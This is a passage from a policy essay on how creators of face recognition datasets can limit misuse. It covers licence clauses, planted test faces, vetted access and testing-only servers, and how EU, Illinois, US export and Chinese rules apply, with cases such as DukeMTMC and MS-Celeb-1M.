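The clause allows a doctoral student to label the faces by ethnicity and compare error rates. If she publishes her labels and model, she has to attach the clause and get each recipient to accept it, which is a nuisance. She would break the third part if she put the model on GitHub under a standard open licence, as most of her colleagues would probably do without thinking about it.

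A camera company might want to train a recognition model to sell to shops and police forces. If it downloads the dataset and accepts terms that forbid police use, selling to the police would clearly breach them. But if it instead downloads a model that a student trained on the dataset, it never accepts those terms, so the dataset's creator has no contract to enforce against it. She could try a copyright claim, but she would have to own the copyright in the photographs and persuade a court that the model is a copy or derivative of them.

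Suppose a police force wants to test recognition software on a face dataset before buying the software, but a clause in the dataset's licence forbids this. If the force applies openly to the dataset's creator, it has to refuse the terms or sign them intending to break them. An ordinary police force in a country with working courts would probably refuse. The clause doesn't stop a force from taking a copy from a file-sharing site or using the gallery of faces it already owns.

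### How would a creator find out?

Dataset creators mostly learn about misuse from published papers, journalists and insiders. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for checking whether users follow behavioural-use clauses as "severely lacking". Software can scan a company's code for licensed components, but it can't easily detect how the company uses them.

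A creator could prepare by planting artificial people in the dataset. She generates 200 invented faces, with several pictures of each, and arranges them in 100 pairs. For each pair she tosses a coin to decide which face goes into the dataset, and she keeps the other secret. Later she gives both faces to a suspect model and notes which one it recognises more reliably. If the model never saw her data, each pair is another coin toss. The chance that at least *k* of the 100 pairs favour the planted face is then

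P = [C(100, k) + C(100, k + 1) + … + C(100, 100)] ÷ 2^100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 100. For *k* = 65 the chance is about 1 in 570. That is a small risk of a false accusation for one model, but a creator who tested 1,000 innocent models would expect about two false alarms. Requiring 70 pairs lowers the risk to about 1 in 25,000 and makes the test miss more of the guilty.

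This calculation doesn't estimate how many models trained on the dataset would go undetected. A hundred planted people among two million might have almost no detectable effect on a model, and anyone who cleans the dataset may remove them as errors. The creator could estimate the miss rate by training her own models with and without the planted faces, though a company might train its models quite differently.

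Without planted faces, a dataset's creator could check whether the model does better on people in the dataset than on similar people outside it. But the model may have learned those faces from another dataset, since datasets such as WebFace42M and MS-Celeb-1M have many people in common.

Either test requires running images through the suspect software, and police forces rarely let outsiders do this. A positive result would show that a developer had trained on the data, which breaches a research-only licence if the developer sells the model. To prove a breach of a behavioural-use clause, the dataset's creator would also need evidence of what the software was for, such as a tender or a contract.

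### Who could sue, and has anyone?

The rights holder can sue for infringement, and the creator can sue anyone who breaks a contract with them. People whom the police track with the resulting software usually can't sue under the licence, because they are not parties to it. A creator may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that an independent developer would struggle to enforce terms against a large corporation, and suggest that creators pool their complaints and seek lawyers who work for free. Suing a state is even harder. In the United States, a copyright owner can sue the federal government only for money, so a court could not order an immigration agency to stop using the pictures. An American university would have little hope of enforcing its terms against police in Xinjiang.

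Henderson and Lemley found that, as of late 2024, no creator of an AI model had gone to court to enforce its terms of use, even though people were openly using image generators to make fake sexual pictures of real people. They doubt cost is the reason, since many of these companies are rich, and think the legal case is weak. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues still described responsible-use clauses as untested in court.

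Microsoft banned redistribution of MS-Celeb-1M in writing and had the lawyers to enforce the ban. There were public breaches, such as the 2019 contest, but Microsoft is not known to have sued anyone. A lawsuit would have drawn attention to its own scraping of the photographs.

A dataset creator who can't sue over a licence breach can still publicise it. Chandrasekhar (2026) notes that the ImpACT licences, from the Allen Institute for AI, provide for public disclosure of violators. Being named might matter to a company that sells cameras to Western shops, but it would not matter to Xinjiang's police.

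### Are such clauses worth writing?

Some critics think behavioural-use clauses are too vague to follow. Contractor and colleagues give the example of a licence for JSON, a common data format, that requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Most people can convince themselves they are not doing evil. The draft clause is more specific because it names police and border agencies, but lawyers could still argue over what counts as watching people.

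Supporters of open-source software object to use restrictions for a different reason: they believe people should be free to run software for any purpose. Restrictions also create practical problems, because somebody who merges ten datasets has to obey ten sets of terms, some of which may be incompatible. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a large text dataset, under an ImpACT licence. It then switched to an open licence, which let it release models trained on Dolma without use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley worry that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research, and they would rather have legislators than companies decide which uses to forbid.

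For face data, I think the harm to research is tolerable if the licence clause still allows fairness testing, and waiting for legislators does little to help people whose government wants the surveillance.

Licence clauses largely bind only the law-abiding, and the audits suggest that even law-abiding people often lose track of the terms. But many of the companies and universities that used these datasets employ people who check licences. Contractor and colleagues point out that company lawyers review licences before engineers may use outside software, so a ban can work without a lawsuit. Some researchers also check. In *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) combined faces from earlier datasets and added labels for skin tone, gender and age. They write that they kept strictly to every source's licence and made sure that each one allowed this. If a licence had forbidden new demographic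 labels, they would presumably have left that dataset out.

A clear ban also gives reviewers and employees something to cite. A surveillance company's paper on recognising race could pass as non-commercial research under MS-Celeb-1M's terms. If the draft clause applied instead, a reviewer could ask what the software was for, and an engineer at the company could show the clause to her manager before the work began.

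## What can creators achieve by deciding who gets access?

Creators who control access to a dataset can refuse to hand it over, whereas a licence only governs what people may do with it once they have it. Controls can range from asking users to tick a box to running a test in which users never see the faces. Stricter controls generally take more resources, and they don't all protect the same people. Keeping images on a locked server protects the people pictured, but may not protect people who are later watched with software developed on that server.

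### Terms to tick and forms to sign

On a click-through page, a visitor ticks a box to accept the terms and the download begins. This takes the creator almost no work and gives them a contract with whoever clicked, but nobody checks who that was. A clear ban on police use might stop an honest engineer at a camera company, but someone less honest can type a false name and download the data anyway.

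The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 research project at Princeton University, made this step harder to ignore. Its organisers gave researchers detailed records on 4,242 American families, many of them disadvantaged, and asked them to predict how the children would be doing at age 15. Participants had to type out their promises instead of ticking a box. The organisers knew that people could lie, but wanted them to think about the families first. The records contain no faces, but *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) describes the access procedure in unusual detail.

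Creators can go further by requiring a signed form. The University of Notre Dame (2024) shares a video dataset for research on recognising people only if the researcher's institution applies in writing and signs the terms. The university decides case by case and can revoke permission for a breach. Somebody has to read and file these forms, but they give creators a list of recipients to contact if they withdraw the data. The requirement keeps out casual downloaders and anyone who can't find an institution to sign, but not surveillance companies or military universities, since they can sign as institutions themselves.

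Anyone who receives a dataset could leak it. If each recipient independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15 percent with 16 recipients, the number approved for the HRT Transgender Dataset, and 63 percent with 100. The 1 percent figure is invented, but a dataset with many recipients will probably leak even if nearly all of them are careful.

### Reviewing each request

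In a case-by-case review, somebody reads the applicant's plans, checks who employs her and who funds the work, and decides whether to grant access. Applicants to the Fragile Families Challenge described their education, research experience and reasons for taking part. One organiser read each application, often checked it online, and sent a summary to a team of eight, who usually had 24 hours to object. Successful applicants received a link to an encrypted file and had to phone for the password.

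The organisers received 472 applications, about ten of which raised concerns. One applicant was working on linking records across massive datasets, and another was interested in re-identification, which means working out who the people in an anonymous dataset are. The organisers talked to both before giving them the data. A third applicant, who had carried out re-identification attacks before, didn't answer a follow-up email and wasn't given the data.

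Lundberg and colleagues write that this took many hours but give no total. If the first reader spent 20 minutes on each application and each of the other seven spent five, the review would have taken about 430 hours, or 11 working weeks, to find ten applications worth a second look.

An applicant can also lie. The organisers still thought the screening was worthwhile because they mostly expected attacks from privacy researchers, who would want to expose a weakness and would probably be honest on a form. They also considered governments and companies, but judged the records to be of little use to them. The creator of a face dataset can't assume that, because police forces and camera companies have obvious uses for faces. A review would still catch applicants who aren't hiding anything, and several surveillance companies published their work on DukeMTMC under their own names.

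### Who sits on the committee

In the United States, committees at the National Institutes of Health decide who may use much of the genetic data from publicly funded studies. They compare each proposed use with what the donors consented to, and researchers must renew their approval every year. A committee for a face dataset could make the same comparison if the people pictured had signed consent forms, but not for photographs scraped from the web, because there would be no consent to check against.

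A committee can also include members of the group pictured. The Navajo Nation, for instance, has its own board that reviews research on its people. Transgender reviewers of the HRT Transgender Dataset would probably have asked early on whether better software could expose someone's past. The creator would have to find these reviewers, pay them and wait for them to meet. Uyghurs in Xinjiang could not serve safely, and even a Uyghur abroad might worry about relatives at home.

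A committee does nothing about leaks from the applicants it approves.

### Keeping the images in one place

A creator can let people analyse the images on her own computers and take away only the results. The Fragile Families organisers prepared a machine for applicants they considered too risky to receive a copy of the data, though they never had to use it. It was locked to the wall in the project director's office, with no internet connection and its drives disabled.

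Face research would need much more powerful machines. Wei and colleagues used eight data-centre chips to score twelve methods of disguising faces on about 100,000 images, and training a recognition model on millions of images takes far more computation. The creator would also need staff to check what users take away.

A trained model is the most valuable thing a user could take from the server. A camera company that is allowed to export its model gets what it wanted without removing any pictures. Embeddings are risky too, because a set of embeddings with names attached can serve as a gallery for identifying people. If the creator lets neither leave, the server is still useful for audits and for comparing methods, but developers will mostly look for data elsewhere.

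### Testing models without showing the images

NIST, the US standards agency, withholds even more. In its face recognition tests, developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see, then publishes the error rates. Lundberg and colleagues mention a similar design, in which researchers upload code and get back only a measure of its error.

Scores can still reveal the test's answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of faces and the server reports the percentage of correct answers. A developer changes his software's answer for one pair, and the score rises by 0.1 points. He now knows the new answer is right, and with enough attempts he could work out all the others and earn a perfect score that doesn't measure how well his software compares faces. The Fragile Families organisers guarded against overuse of their test data by scoring entries on one eighth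 of the families during the contest and keeping another three eighths for the final result. A creator can also limit the number of attempts. A developer could also write software that tries to send out the images themselves, so the server should have no internet connection and return only a few numbers.

Keeping the images and testing other people's software on them protects the people pictured better than any other form of sharing, but it doesn't stop surveillance companies from benefiting. Chinese companies that supply the police have entered NIST's tests, and a good result helps them sell their products. A creator who doesn't want to help such companies still has to decide whose software to test.

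### Publishing instructions instead of pictures

Some researchers release no images of their own. Wei and colleagues built a benchmark from MegaFace and three other datasets, but they share only scripts, file names and identity codes, with no pictures or embeddings, so users need their own copies of the source datasets to rebuild it. *SEEC* (Nahass, Fleishaker and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to 4.35 million pictures of eyes cropped from 14 public face datasets. Where a source's licence forbids sharing its pictures, the researchers provide file lists, crop coordinates and code so that authorised users can make the same crops. They did not release the project's more than 35,000 clinical photographs, but may share them after an institutional review and a signed agreement.

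Referring users to the original providers costs little and creates no new copies, but it relies on someone else to control the originals. Wei and colleagues do this, but MegaFace's creators stopped distributing it in 2020 and WebFace42M's download page has disappeared. Researchers with old copies can still rebuild the benchmark, while newcomers may have to look for unofficial ones. A release designed to protect privacy could therefore increase demand for leaked data.

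A creator can also choose not to release a dataset. *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) reports interviews with 18 dataset creators, one of whom described satellite images of refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur. He never released the images because he feared that an army or a terrorist group might use tools developed from them.

### Three users of DukeMTMC, reconsidered

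The following is a reconstruction of how three groups might have fared if Duke's team had shared its footage only on request, as its ethics board had approved. In reality, none of the groups had to apply, and no committee considered them.

In *Attention-Aware Compositional Network for Person Re-identification* (2018), Xu, Zhao and colleagues at SenseNets, SenseTime and the University of Sydney presented software that finds the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. They named tracking suspects and searching for missing children as uses.

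In *Tracking by Animation*, He, Li and colleagues (2018) found a way to train tracking software on unlabelled video. They were affiliated with China's National University of Defense Technology and Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and with University College London and the Alan Turing Institute.

The university researchers behind *DukeMTMC4ReID* (2017) ran person-detection software over the Duke footage to turn it into a new dataset for re-identifying pedestrians.

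| Form of access | Surveillance companies with a Sydney co-author | Military university with a London co-author | University researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through terms | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Signed institutional form | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Review of purpose and funding | Refused if the rules bar police suppliers | Refused if the rules bar military users | Approved |
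| Committee including Duke students | Probably refused | Probably refused | Uncertain |
| Analysis on Duke's servers | Same as under review, but no images leave | Same as under review, but no images leave | Could experiment, but not release a dataset |
| Model testing only | Could get a score | Could get a score, but not train on the footage | Could not make the dataset |

A form requiring an institutional address would have blocked the Gmail account given as the contact on He and colleagues' paper, but the London co-author could have applied instead. A reviewer who looked only at purpose would have had little reason to refuse access for either paper, since both fit what the dataset was for. The reviewer would have needed a rule about who the users were to refuse them. She would also have known less than we do now, because the SenseNets leak came a year later.

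Stricter screening of applicants at Duke would probably not have affected Xu and colleagues, because they used DukeMTMC-reID, a set of pedestrian images cropped from the original footage. That set was already on GitHub when *Unlabeled Samples Generated by GAN Improve the Person Re-identification Baseline in vitro* (2017) cited its address there. To keep the images from SenseNets, the Duke team would have had to stop academics from resharing them, and almost any reviewer would have approved those academics. Keeping the footage on a server would have prevented resharing. A signed ban might have worked too, since academics who share a derivative openly would probably have obeyed a contract that clearly forbade it. Duke did neither, and the cropped images are still circulating six years after it closed its website, with *Learning Informative Attention Weights for Person Re-Identification* (2025)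 using them as a benchmark.

If the creators of the Duke footage had refused access, Xu and colleagues would have lost one of the six benchmarks they used. The loss would have been greater for He and colleagues, because the Duke footage was their only real video and their other two test sets were artificial.

### Vetting people without judging them by nationality

Banning all applicants in China, as a creator might want to do after reading about SenseNets, would probably have turned away far more ordinary researchers than police suppliers. Out of 143 verified papers from China, Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* page names 13 works by Chinese surveillance companies, military universities and one other university, though he may have missed some. The ban would also have been easy to get round, as the co-authors in Sydney and London show.

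Asking every applicant the same questions is fairer and probably more effective. Creators could ask who will handle the images, who employs each of those people, who pays for the work, and whether any employer sells to police, border or military bodies. Reviewers can check many answers against papers, tenders and company websites. A full list of names would have revealed the military affiliation of He and colleagues even if the application had come from London. A consistent rule would also exclude some Western users, such as the US Department of Homeland Security and a company that had worked with Britain's Ministry of Defence.

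Asking every applicant the same questions doesn't remove every difficulty. An honest professor at a state university in Xinjiang may be unable to refuse if the police demand her files. An American working there would face the same demand, because the risk comes from where the data is kept, not from the researcher's nationality. A creator could give both of them access through a server instead of a copy, as the Fragile Families organisers planned to do with their riskiest applicants. In some cases, government limits on sending data abroad will already determine what access the creator can offer.

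### Who pays, and who gets shut out

The Fragile Families organisers had grants and could rely on study staff who had been handling data requests for more than 15 years. Few creators of face datasets have these resources. Many of the people Orr and Crawford interviewed had little money or computing power, and some felt powerless over what others did with their data. Researchers have used Labeled Faces in the Wild for nearly two decades, and no laboratory is likely to keep eight reviewers available for that long. If a doctoral student runs the process, requests may go unanswered once she graduates.

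Research funders could pay for access reviews as part of the original grant. A creator could also hand the reviews to a library or data-sharing platform, as Sony did with its fairness benchmark. Charging applicants would raise money too, but poorer universities would find it hardest to pay.

Paperwork can exclude people as effectively as a fee. A lecturer at a small university may wait months for an authorised person to sign an agreement, and a freelance journalist may have nobody to sign it. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge sometimes spoke to a student's adviser when the student had little experience, which is kinder than a refusal but takes more time. Server access could help poorer institutions if somebody else paid for the computing, because they wouldn't need their own expensive chips or secure storage.

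Creators may also not want outside auditors to examine their datasets. Keyes and Austin had to use a public records law to find out how the HRT Transgender Dataset had spread. A laboratory that decides who can use its dataset can reject critics and give caution as the reason. Someone outside the laboratory should therefore hear appeals, and auditors should be able to qualify by explaining their methods and how they will store the data, even if they have no university affiliation.

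### When an approved user changes purpose

A graduate student who gets a face dataset to study tracking might later join a camera company and take the files with her. An access agreement can name everyone allowed to use the images, expire after a year and require a new application for a new employer or purpose. But if she has a copy, the creator depends on her to report the change, and revoking her permission doesn't delete the files. If she was working on a server the creator controls, the creator can close her account, but that doesn't affect any model she has already taken away.

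A more dependable precaution is to give each user less data. The study behind the Fragile Families Challenge does this with its most sensitive files, so a researcher who studies neighbourhoods gets neighbourhood data but no genetic data. Duke's team wanted to help people study movement, which rarely depends on seeing a face. The team could have masked the students' faces before sharing the video, probably without hindering tracking research much, and nobody could then have used the video to build a face recognition dataset.

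## What do privacy, AI and export laws add to a creator's own rules?

Laws can bind people who never accepted a creator's terms, and some let regulators impose fines or let the people pictured sue. The European Union restricts face data and some of its uses, Illinois requires consent for face scans, and the US government limits what Americans may send to certain foreign buyers. Most of these laws protect only people in the place that passed them. Several are also more lenient about data that anyone can download than about data that one laboratory gives to another.

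### Europe's ban on scraping faces

Article 5 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) bans a short list of practices. The original bans took effect in February 2025, and regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking one.

The EU bans the sale and use of AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras. *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes a tool that indiscriminately takes faces from social media to create a database of several billion images, which closely resembles how Clearview AI built its gallery.

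The EU AI Act's scraping ban applies to the scraping system, not to the pictures once someone has them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban doesn't cover scraping without AI. The ban also doesn't seem to stop police from using a database scraped before it took effect, and it's unclear whether they could use one made outside Europe.

Lawyers must also decide whether a training set counts as a face recognition database. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a database counts under the European Commission's guidelines if it can be used for recognition, even if it has other purposes. The law firm Wiggin notes that face databases not used for recognition are exempt. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a summary by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that collects millions of social media photographs to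 train recognition models. A collection of named faces like MS-Celeb-1M could be used to match new photographs to names, so the ban would probably apply to anyone who scraped one in Europe today with an AI tool, unless the scraping counted as targeted.

Under the guidelines, scraping is untargeted if it takes as much as possible without focusing on a particular person or group. Collecting pictures of specific people or a predefined group for law enforcement is targeted, so the ban doesn't cover it. A scraper that collected only Uyghur faces might therefore fall outside the ban, even though it would be much more useful for tracking Uyghurs than a banned scraper that collected everyone's. One could even argue that MS-Celeb-1M was targeted, because Microsoft worked from a list of names. Data protection law would still apply in both cases.

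The Act also exempts AI systems made and used solely for scientific research, because the European Union says the law should respect freedom of science. A university that writes its own scraper to build a research dataset may therefore be exempt, even though surveillance companies have used several datasets of this kind.

### The ban on sorting faces by race or religion

A second ban covers software that uses people's biometric data to work out their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. A station camera that flags every passer-by who looks Uyghur seems a clear case. But the ban applies only to software that categorises individuals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a system that analyses a group without singling anyone out is allowed, and so is sorting people by skin or eye colour.

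Migration status and gender identity are not on the list. Software that recognises a transgender woman despite hormone treatment doesn't infer any of the listed traits, so this ban would not cover it.

A single clause exempts both "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement" from the ban. If the second exception stands alone, police may sort anyone's face by race, and the ban hardly restricts them. If it depends on the first, they may only sort images they hold lawfully. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the police exception as applying to lawfully acquired datasets and gives fairly narrow examples, such as labelling scars and tattoos to identify victims in abuse images. The narrower reading makes more sense of the ban, but police lawyers could still argue for the broader one.

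The first exception helps fairness research by letting creators label lawfully collected faces by ethnicity to check whether a training set is balanced. The ban doesn't restrict who receives those labels.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, is stricter about sharing. It lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnic labels, to find and correct bias when no other data will do, but they may not give the data to anyone else and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A company could use this provision to build a private test set of labelled faces, but would need another legal basis, such as the consent Sony obtained for FHIBE, to publish one. The amendment also postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 or later. Such systems include software that sorts people by sensitive traits without breaking the ban,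 according to the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024).

Neither ban stops exports. As amended, *Article 2* of the EU's AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, and foreign systems whose results are used there. A European company that sold a Uyghur classifier only to police in China would apparently break neither ban. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

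### Face data and the research exemptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the pictures and binds organisations in the EU, as well as some foreign ones that monitor people there. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data. It becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that can identify the person, for example by turning it into an embedding. Using biometric data to identify someone is forbidden unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national research law. A label giving someone's ethnic origin gets the same protection, even if nobody runs face recognition on the picture.

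Regulators have enforced these rules against Clearview, which scrapes face images. Italy and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it, which made the fines difficult to collect.

Researchers get more freedom. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published a draft for public comment, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). It offers six signs that a project is genuine research:

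- It follows a systematic method.
- It keeps to the field's ethical standards.
- Others can check the results.
- Qualified researchers work independently.
- The aim is to add to general knowledge and wellbeing.
- The work could contribute something new.

A project with all six can be presumed to be research. If it has fewer, the people running it have to justify calling it research. Companies can qualify. Police funding would not automatically disqualify a laboratory, but it would count against the laboratory if the police chose its research questions or could block publication.

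Researchers who qualify may reuse data collected for another purpose without showing that the two purposes are compatible. They may keep it longer, and may refuse to delete a person's data if deletion would seriously harm the research. Compatibility is also presumed when one organisation gives data to another for research. These rules could make it fairly easy for laboratories to pass a face dataset on, although each recipient still needs its own legal basis.

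The EDPB sets a stricter standard for consent, advising researchers not to rely on it if they doubt that people are free to refuse. It gives pupils and disenfranchised people as examples of those who may not be. Under European law, there would have been reason to doubt that the Uyghur students at Dalian Minzu University were free to refuse. For sensitive data on social media, the board distinguishes between what people deliberately post about themselves and what a friend posts about them. The HRT Transgender Dataset's creators might have argued that its subjects had made their transitions public, but they would still have needed a legal basis for copying and sharing the videos.

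The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. In July 2026 the proposal was still going through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Illinois and the Diversity in Faces lawsuits

The United States has no general federal law on face data, but Illinois passed a Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Before collecting biometric data, a private organisation must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written permission. The law covers a "scan of face geometry" but exempts ordinary photographs. People can sue without proving they lost money, and damages are set at $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one breach.

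Those sums are large for a dataset creator. If a million scraped faces included 10,000 people from Illinois, negligence alone could cost

10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million.

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset included facial measurements, such as distances between features. Two Illinois residents whose Flickr pictures were in it sued IBM in 2020, and a federal judge let most of their claims go ahead. They also sued companies that had obtained copies, including Microsoft and Amazon. Illinois law gave them a right to sue these companies that a contract with IBM could not have, because the law applies to anyone who obtains a person's face scan without permission.

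Microsoft and Amazon won their cases in October 2022 because the Illinois law covers only conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, and the judge found that the companies' conduct did not. At Microsoft, a contractor in Washington State and an intern in New York had downloaded the dataset.

The law also exempts state and local agencies and contractors working for them, so it does little to restrict police use. It exempts financial institutions too, and judges have dismissed cases against several universities because their student loan business puts them in that category. Many of the laboratories that create face datasets could therefore be exempt.

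### American limits on sending data and technology to China

A US Justice Department rule restricts some transfers of Americans' personal data. It took effect in April 2025 and names six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba (CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*). It was still in the federal code in July 2026. The threshold for biometric data is about 1,000 people (Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas*, 2025), so a dataset the size of DukeMTMC, with around 2,000 people, would exceed it.

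Whether the rule applies depends on the kind of data and the kind of deal, as well as the dataset's size. The rule defines biometric identifiers as facial images and other traits enrolled in a biometric system, along with the templates the system makes, so a folder of campus video may not qualify. The main ban covers sales, licensing and similar commercial deals, so a free exchange between two university laboratories may also be exempt. When an American organisation sells covered data to a foreign buyer outside the countries of concern, the contract must forbid the buyer from passing the data on to one of those countries. For these sales, the law requires a term that dataset creators have usually had to think of themselves.

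The rule is meant to protect national security. The US Department of Justice says hostile countries could use such data to analyse Americans' lifestyles and spending habits. The rule does not cover a dataset containing only Uyghurs in China, because none of the people in it are in the United States or have American citizenship or residence.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department also put 28 organisations on its Entity List, saying they had taken part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang and eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu. The department added CloudWalk and SenseNets in 2020. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence.

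The list does not stop these companies from downloading what Americans publish. Export rules do not cover software or technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, including files on an open website. They also do not cover the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. The reasoning is that nobody can keep a public document from one reader, and that requiring licenses for publications would obstruct science and free speech. China's National University of Defense Technology had been on the Entity List since February 2015, but this did not stop it from using the freely downloadable Brainwash café images in papers it published later.

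### What changes when a dataset is no longer open

If a creator moves a dataset from open release to controlled access, the exemption for published material may no longer apply, because the dataset is no longer freely available to the public. Sending a copy to Hikvision could then require a licence. A ban on redistribution alone might have the same effect, since the exemption covers only material that people may freely pass on. Microsoft banned redistribution of MS-Celeb-1M, so it is debatable whether that dataset ever counted as published.

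Export rules may not cover photographs, because they define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. Labelled training images might fit that definition, but a plain collection of portraits probably would not. A trained model is more clearly covered because it is software. Giving one privately to SenseTime could break the law, but posting it publicly on GitHub would generally be legal.

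The Justice Department's rule has a similar exception for data lawfully available through unrestricted, open-access repositories. Under both rules, a cautious university lawyer therefore has a reason to prefer open release, which needs no screening and carries less risk of an export violation. A creator who wants to keep faces from surveillance companies should still control access. This creates some legal work, but reviewers can check applicants against a public list of names and have a legal reason to refuse. The list is far from complete and may omit a laboratory that works with a listed company.

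### China's rules on face recognition

China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and its police ministry jointly issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect in June 2025. Organisations must have a specific purpose and a real need before they use face recognition, and must tell people about it. They may not make it the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Anyone who stores the faces of 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities. These rules are useful protections against intrusive landlords and shops.

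These rules limit the police much less. Face recognition cameras are allowed in public places if they are necessary for "public security" and marked with a sign. Another law can waive the duty to inform people. People can complain to the authorities that supervise compliance, but the police are among those authorities.

The measures define face recognition as technology that distinguishes a person's identity. Software that sorts faces into Uyghur and non-Uyghur without identifying anyone falls outside that definition. A draft from August 2023 would have banned using face recognition to analyse people's race, ethnicity or religion, except for national security, public safety or emergencies, or with the person's consent. The final version dropped this ban. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* says regulators made changes to avoid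 excessive restrictions, but does not link that aim to this omission. The exceptions would have let police continue such analysis, though the ban might have stopped some private companies.

These measures exempt research and algorithm training, so a Chinese laboratory can train on a foreign dataset without following them, although China's general privacy law still applies.

The table summarises how far each law reaches. "Use" means running a finished system on people.

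| Law | Whom it binds | Dataset | Trained model | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scraping ban | Sellers and users of scraping systems in the EU | Only while someone builds or expands it | No | No |
| EU categorisation ban | Sellers and users in the EU | No, if lawfully acquired | Yes, if sold there for this purpose | Yes, with an exception for policing |
| GDPR | Organisations in the EU and some outside | Yes | If it still contains personal data | Yes, but police have a separate law |
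| Illinois law | Private organisations acting mainly in Illinois | Face scans, not plain photographs | Unclear | Yes, if it scans faces |
| US bulk data rule | People and organisations in the US | Yes, if large enough and not open | Probably not | No |
| US Entity List | Anyone exporting items under US rules | Unclear, and not if published | Yes, unless published | No |
| China's measures | Anyone using face recognition in mainland China | Not for research or training | Not for research or training | Only if it identifies people |

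### One dataset sent abroad

Suppose a Dutch university has 12,000 photographs of 800 Uyghurs living in Europe, labelled by ethnicity. The people pictured agreed to research on errors in face recognition. A Chinese laboratory that gets a third of its money from a police bureau asks for a copy to study recognition in poor light.

The GDPR applies first, and it requires the university to check whether the consent covers this project and whether the laboratory is doing genuine research. The EDPB also tells researchers to consider the consequences for vulnerable groups and for relatives of the people pictured. Many Uyghurs in Europe have family in Xinjiang, so following this advice would mean considering what police there might do with a list of faces from abroad.

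The EU has not recognised China's data protection as equivalent to its own, so the university would normally also need a standard contract with the laboratory before sending it the data. It would have to check whether Chinese law lets the authorities obtain the pictures despite the contract. The police would not be a party to the contract, and they already fund the laboratory. The university would struggle to conclude that the pictures would be safe, so the GDPR would probably forbid the transfer.

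The university would need a legal basis to publish people's ethnicity by posting the dataset on an open website, even though the EU's highest court ruled in 2003 that putting personal data on a web page is not in itself a transfer to every country where people can read it. Those people's consent to research on errors would not provide that basis.

The university could instead test the laboratory's software on its own computers and return only the error rates. No pictures would leave the university, so the transfer rules would not prevent this. None of these laws clearly forbids telling the laboratory how well its software works on Uyghurs.

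EU export law is unlikely to stop the university either. It can require a licence for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression or serious human rights abuses. But the rule is aimed at items specially designed for covert surveillance, and a dataset made to measure errors doesn't fit that description well. The AI Act's bans don't apply to sending a dataset abroad, and American law has little effect on European pictures held by a European university.

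If the university sent the pictures anyway, the Dutch regulator could fine it and the 800 people could claim compensation. Neither could make the Chinese laboratory delete a model it had already trained. China's measures would not cover the training, or later police use of an ethnicity classifier built from the pictures. A Uyghur woman in Urumqi whom that classifier flagged would have no claim under the GDPR, because her picture was never in the dataset and the GDPR does not apply to the police who scanned her.

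The university could satisfy the transfer rules more easily if it were sending images of Palestinians to a laboratory in Tel Aviv. The European Commission has recognised Israel's data protection as adequate since 2011, so the university would not need a special contract. It would still have to consider the risk to the people pictured, and the Commission's decision would not help with that because the Commission assessed Israel's privacy law, not how its army treats a minority.

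## Would restricting research datasets change what surveillance agencies can do?

Restricting research datasets would probably make little difference to a national police force that has its own photographs and can hire companies to process them. A small agency or a new company would lose more, and so would anyone trying to recognise a group that no government has on file. Sceptics argue that states and companies already hold a lot of face data, and that artificial faces and general AI models could replace a specialised dataset. Supporters of restrictions reply that, besides pictures, agencies also get trained models and ways of testing them from public research.

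### What states and their suppliers already hold

Wei and colleagues assembled a pool of about 69.55 million images of 3.12 million people from MegaFace and three other research datasets. The US Department of Homeland Security's databases hold more than 1.2 billion images, about 17 times as many. Companies also have large private collections. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists a Facebook training set from 2015 with 500 million images of 10 million people.

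Research datasets also have few pictures of many groups that an agency might want to watch. After Wei and colleagues removed poor-quality images from their pool, 69.5 percent of the remaining faces were classed as White and 1.3 percent as Southeast Asian.

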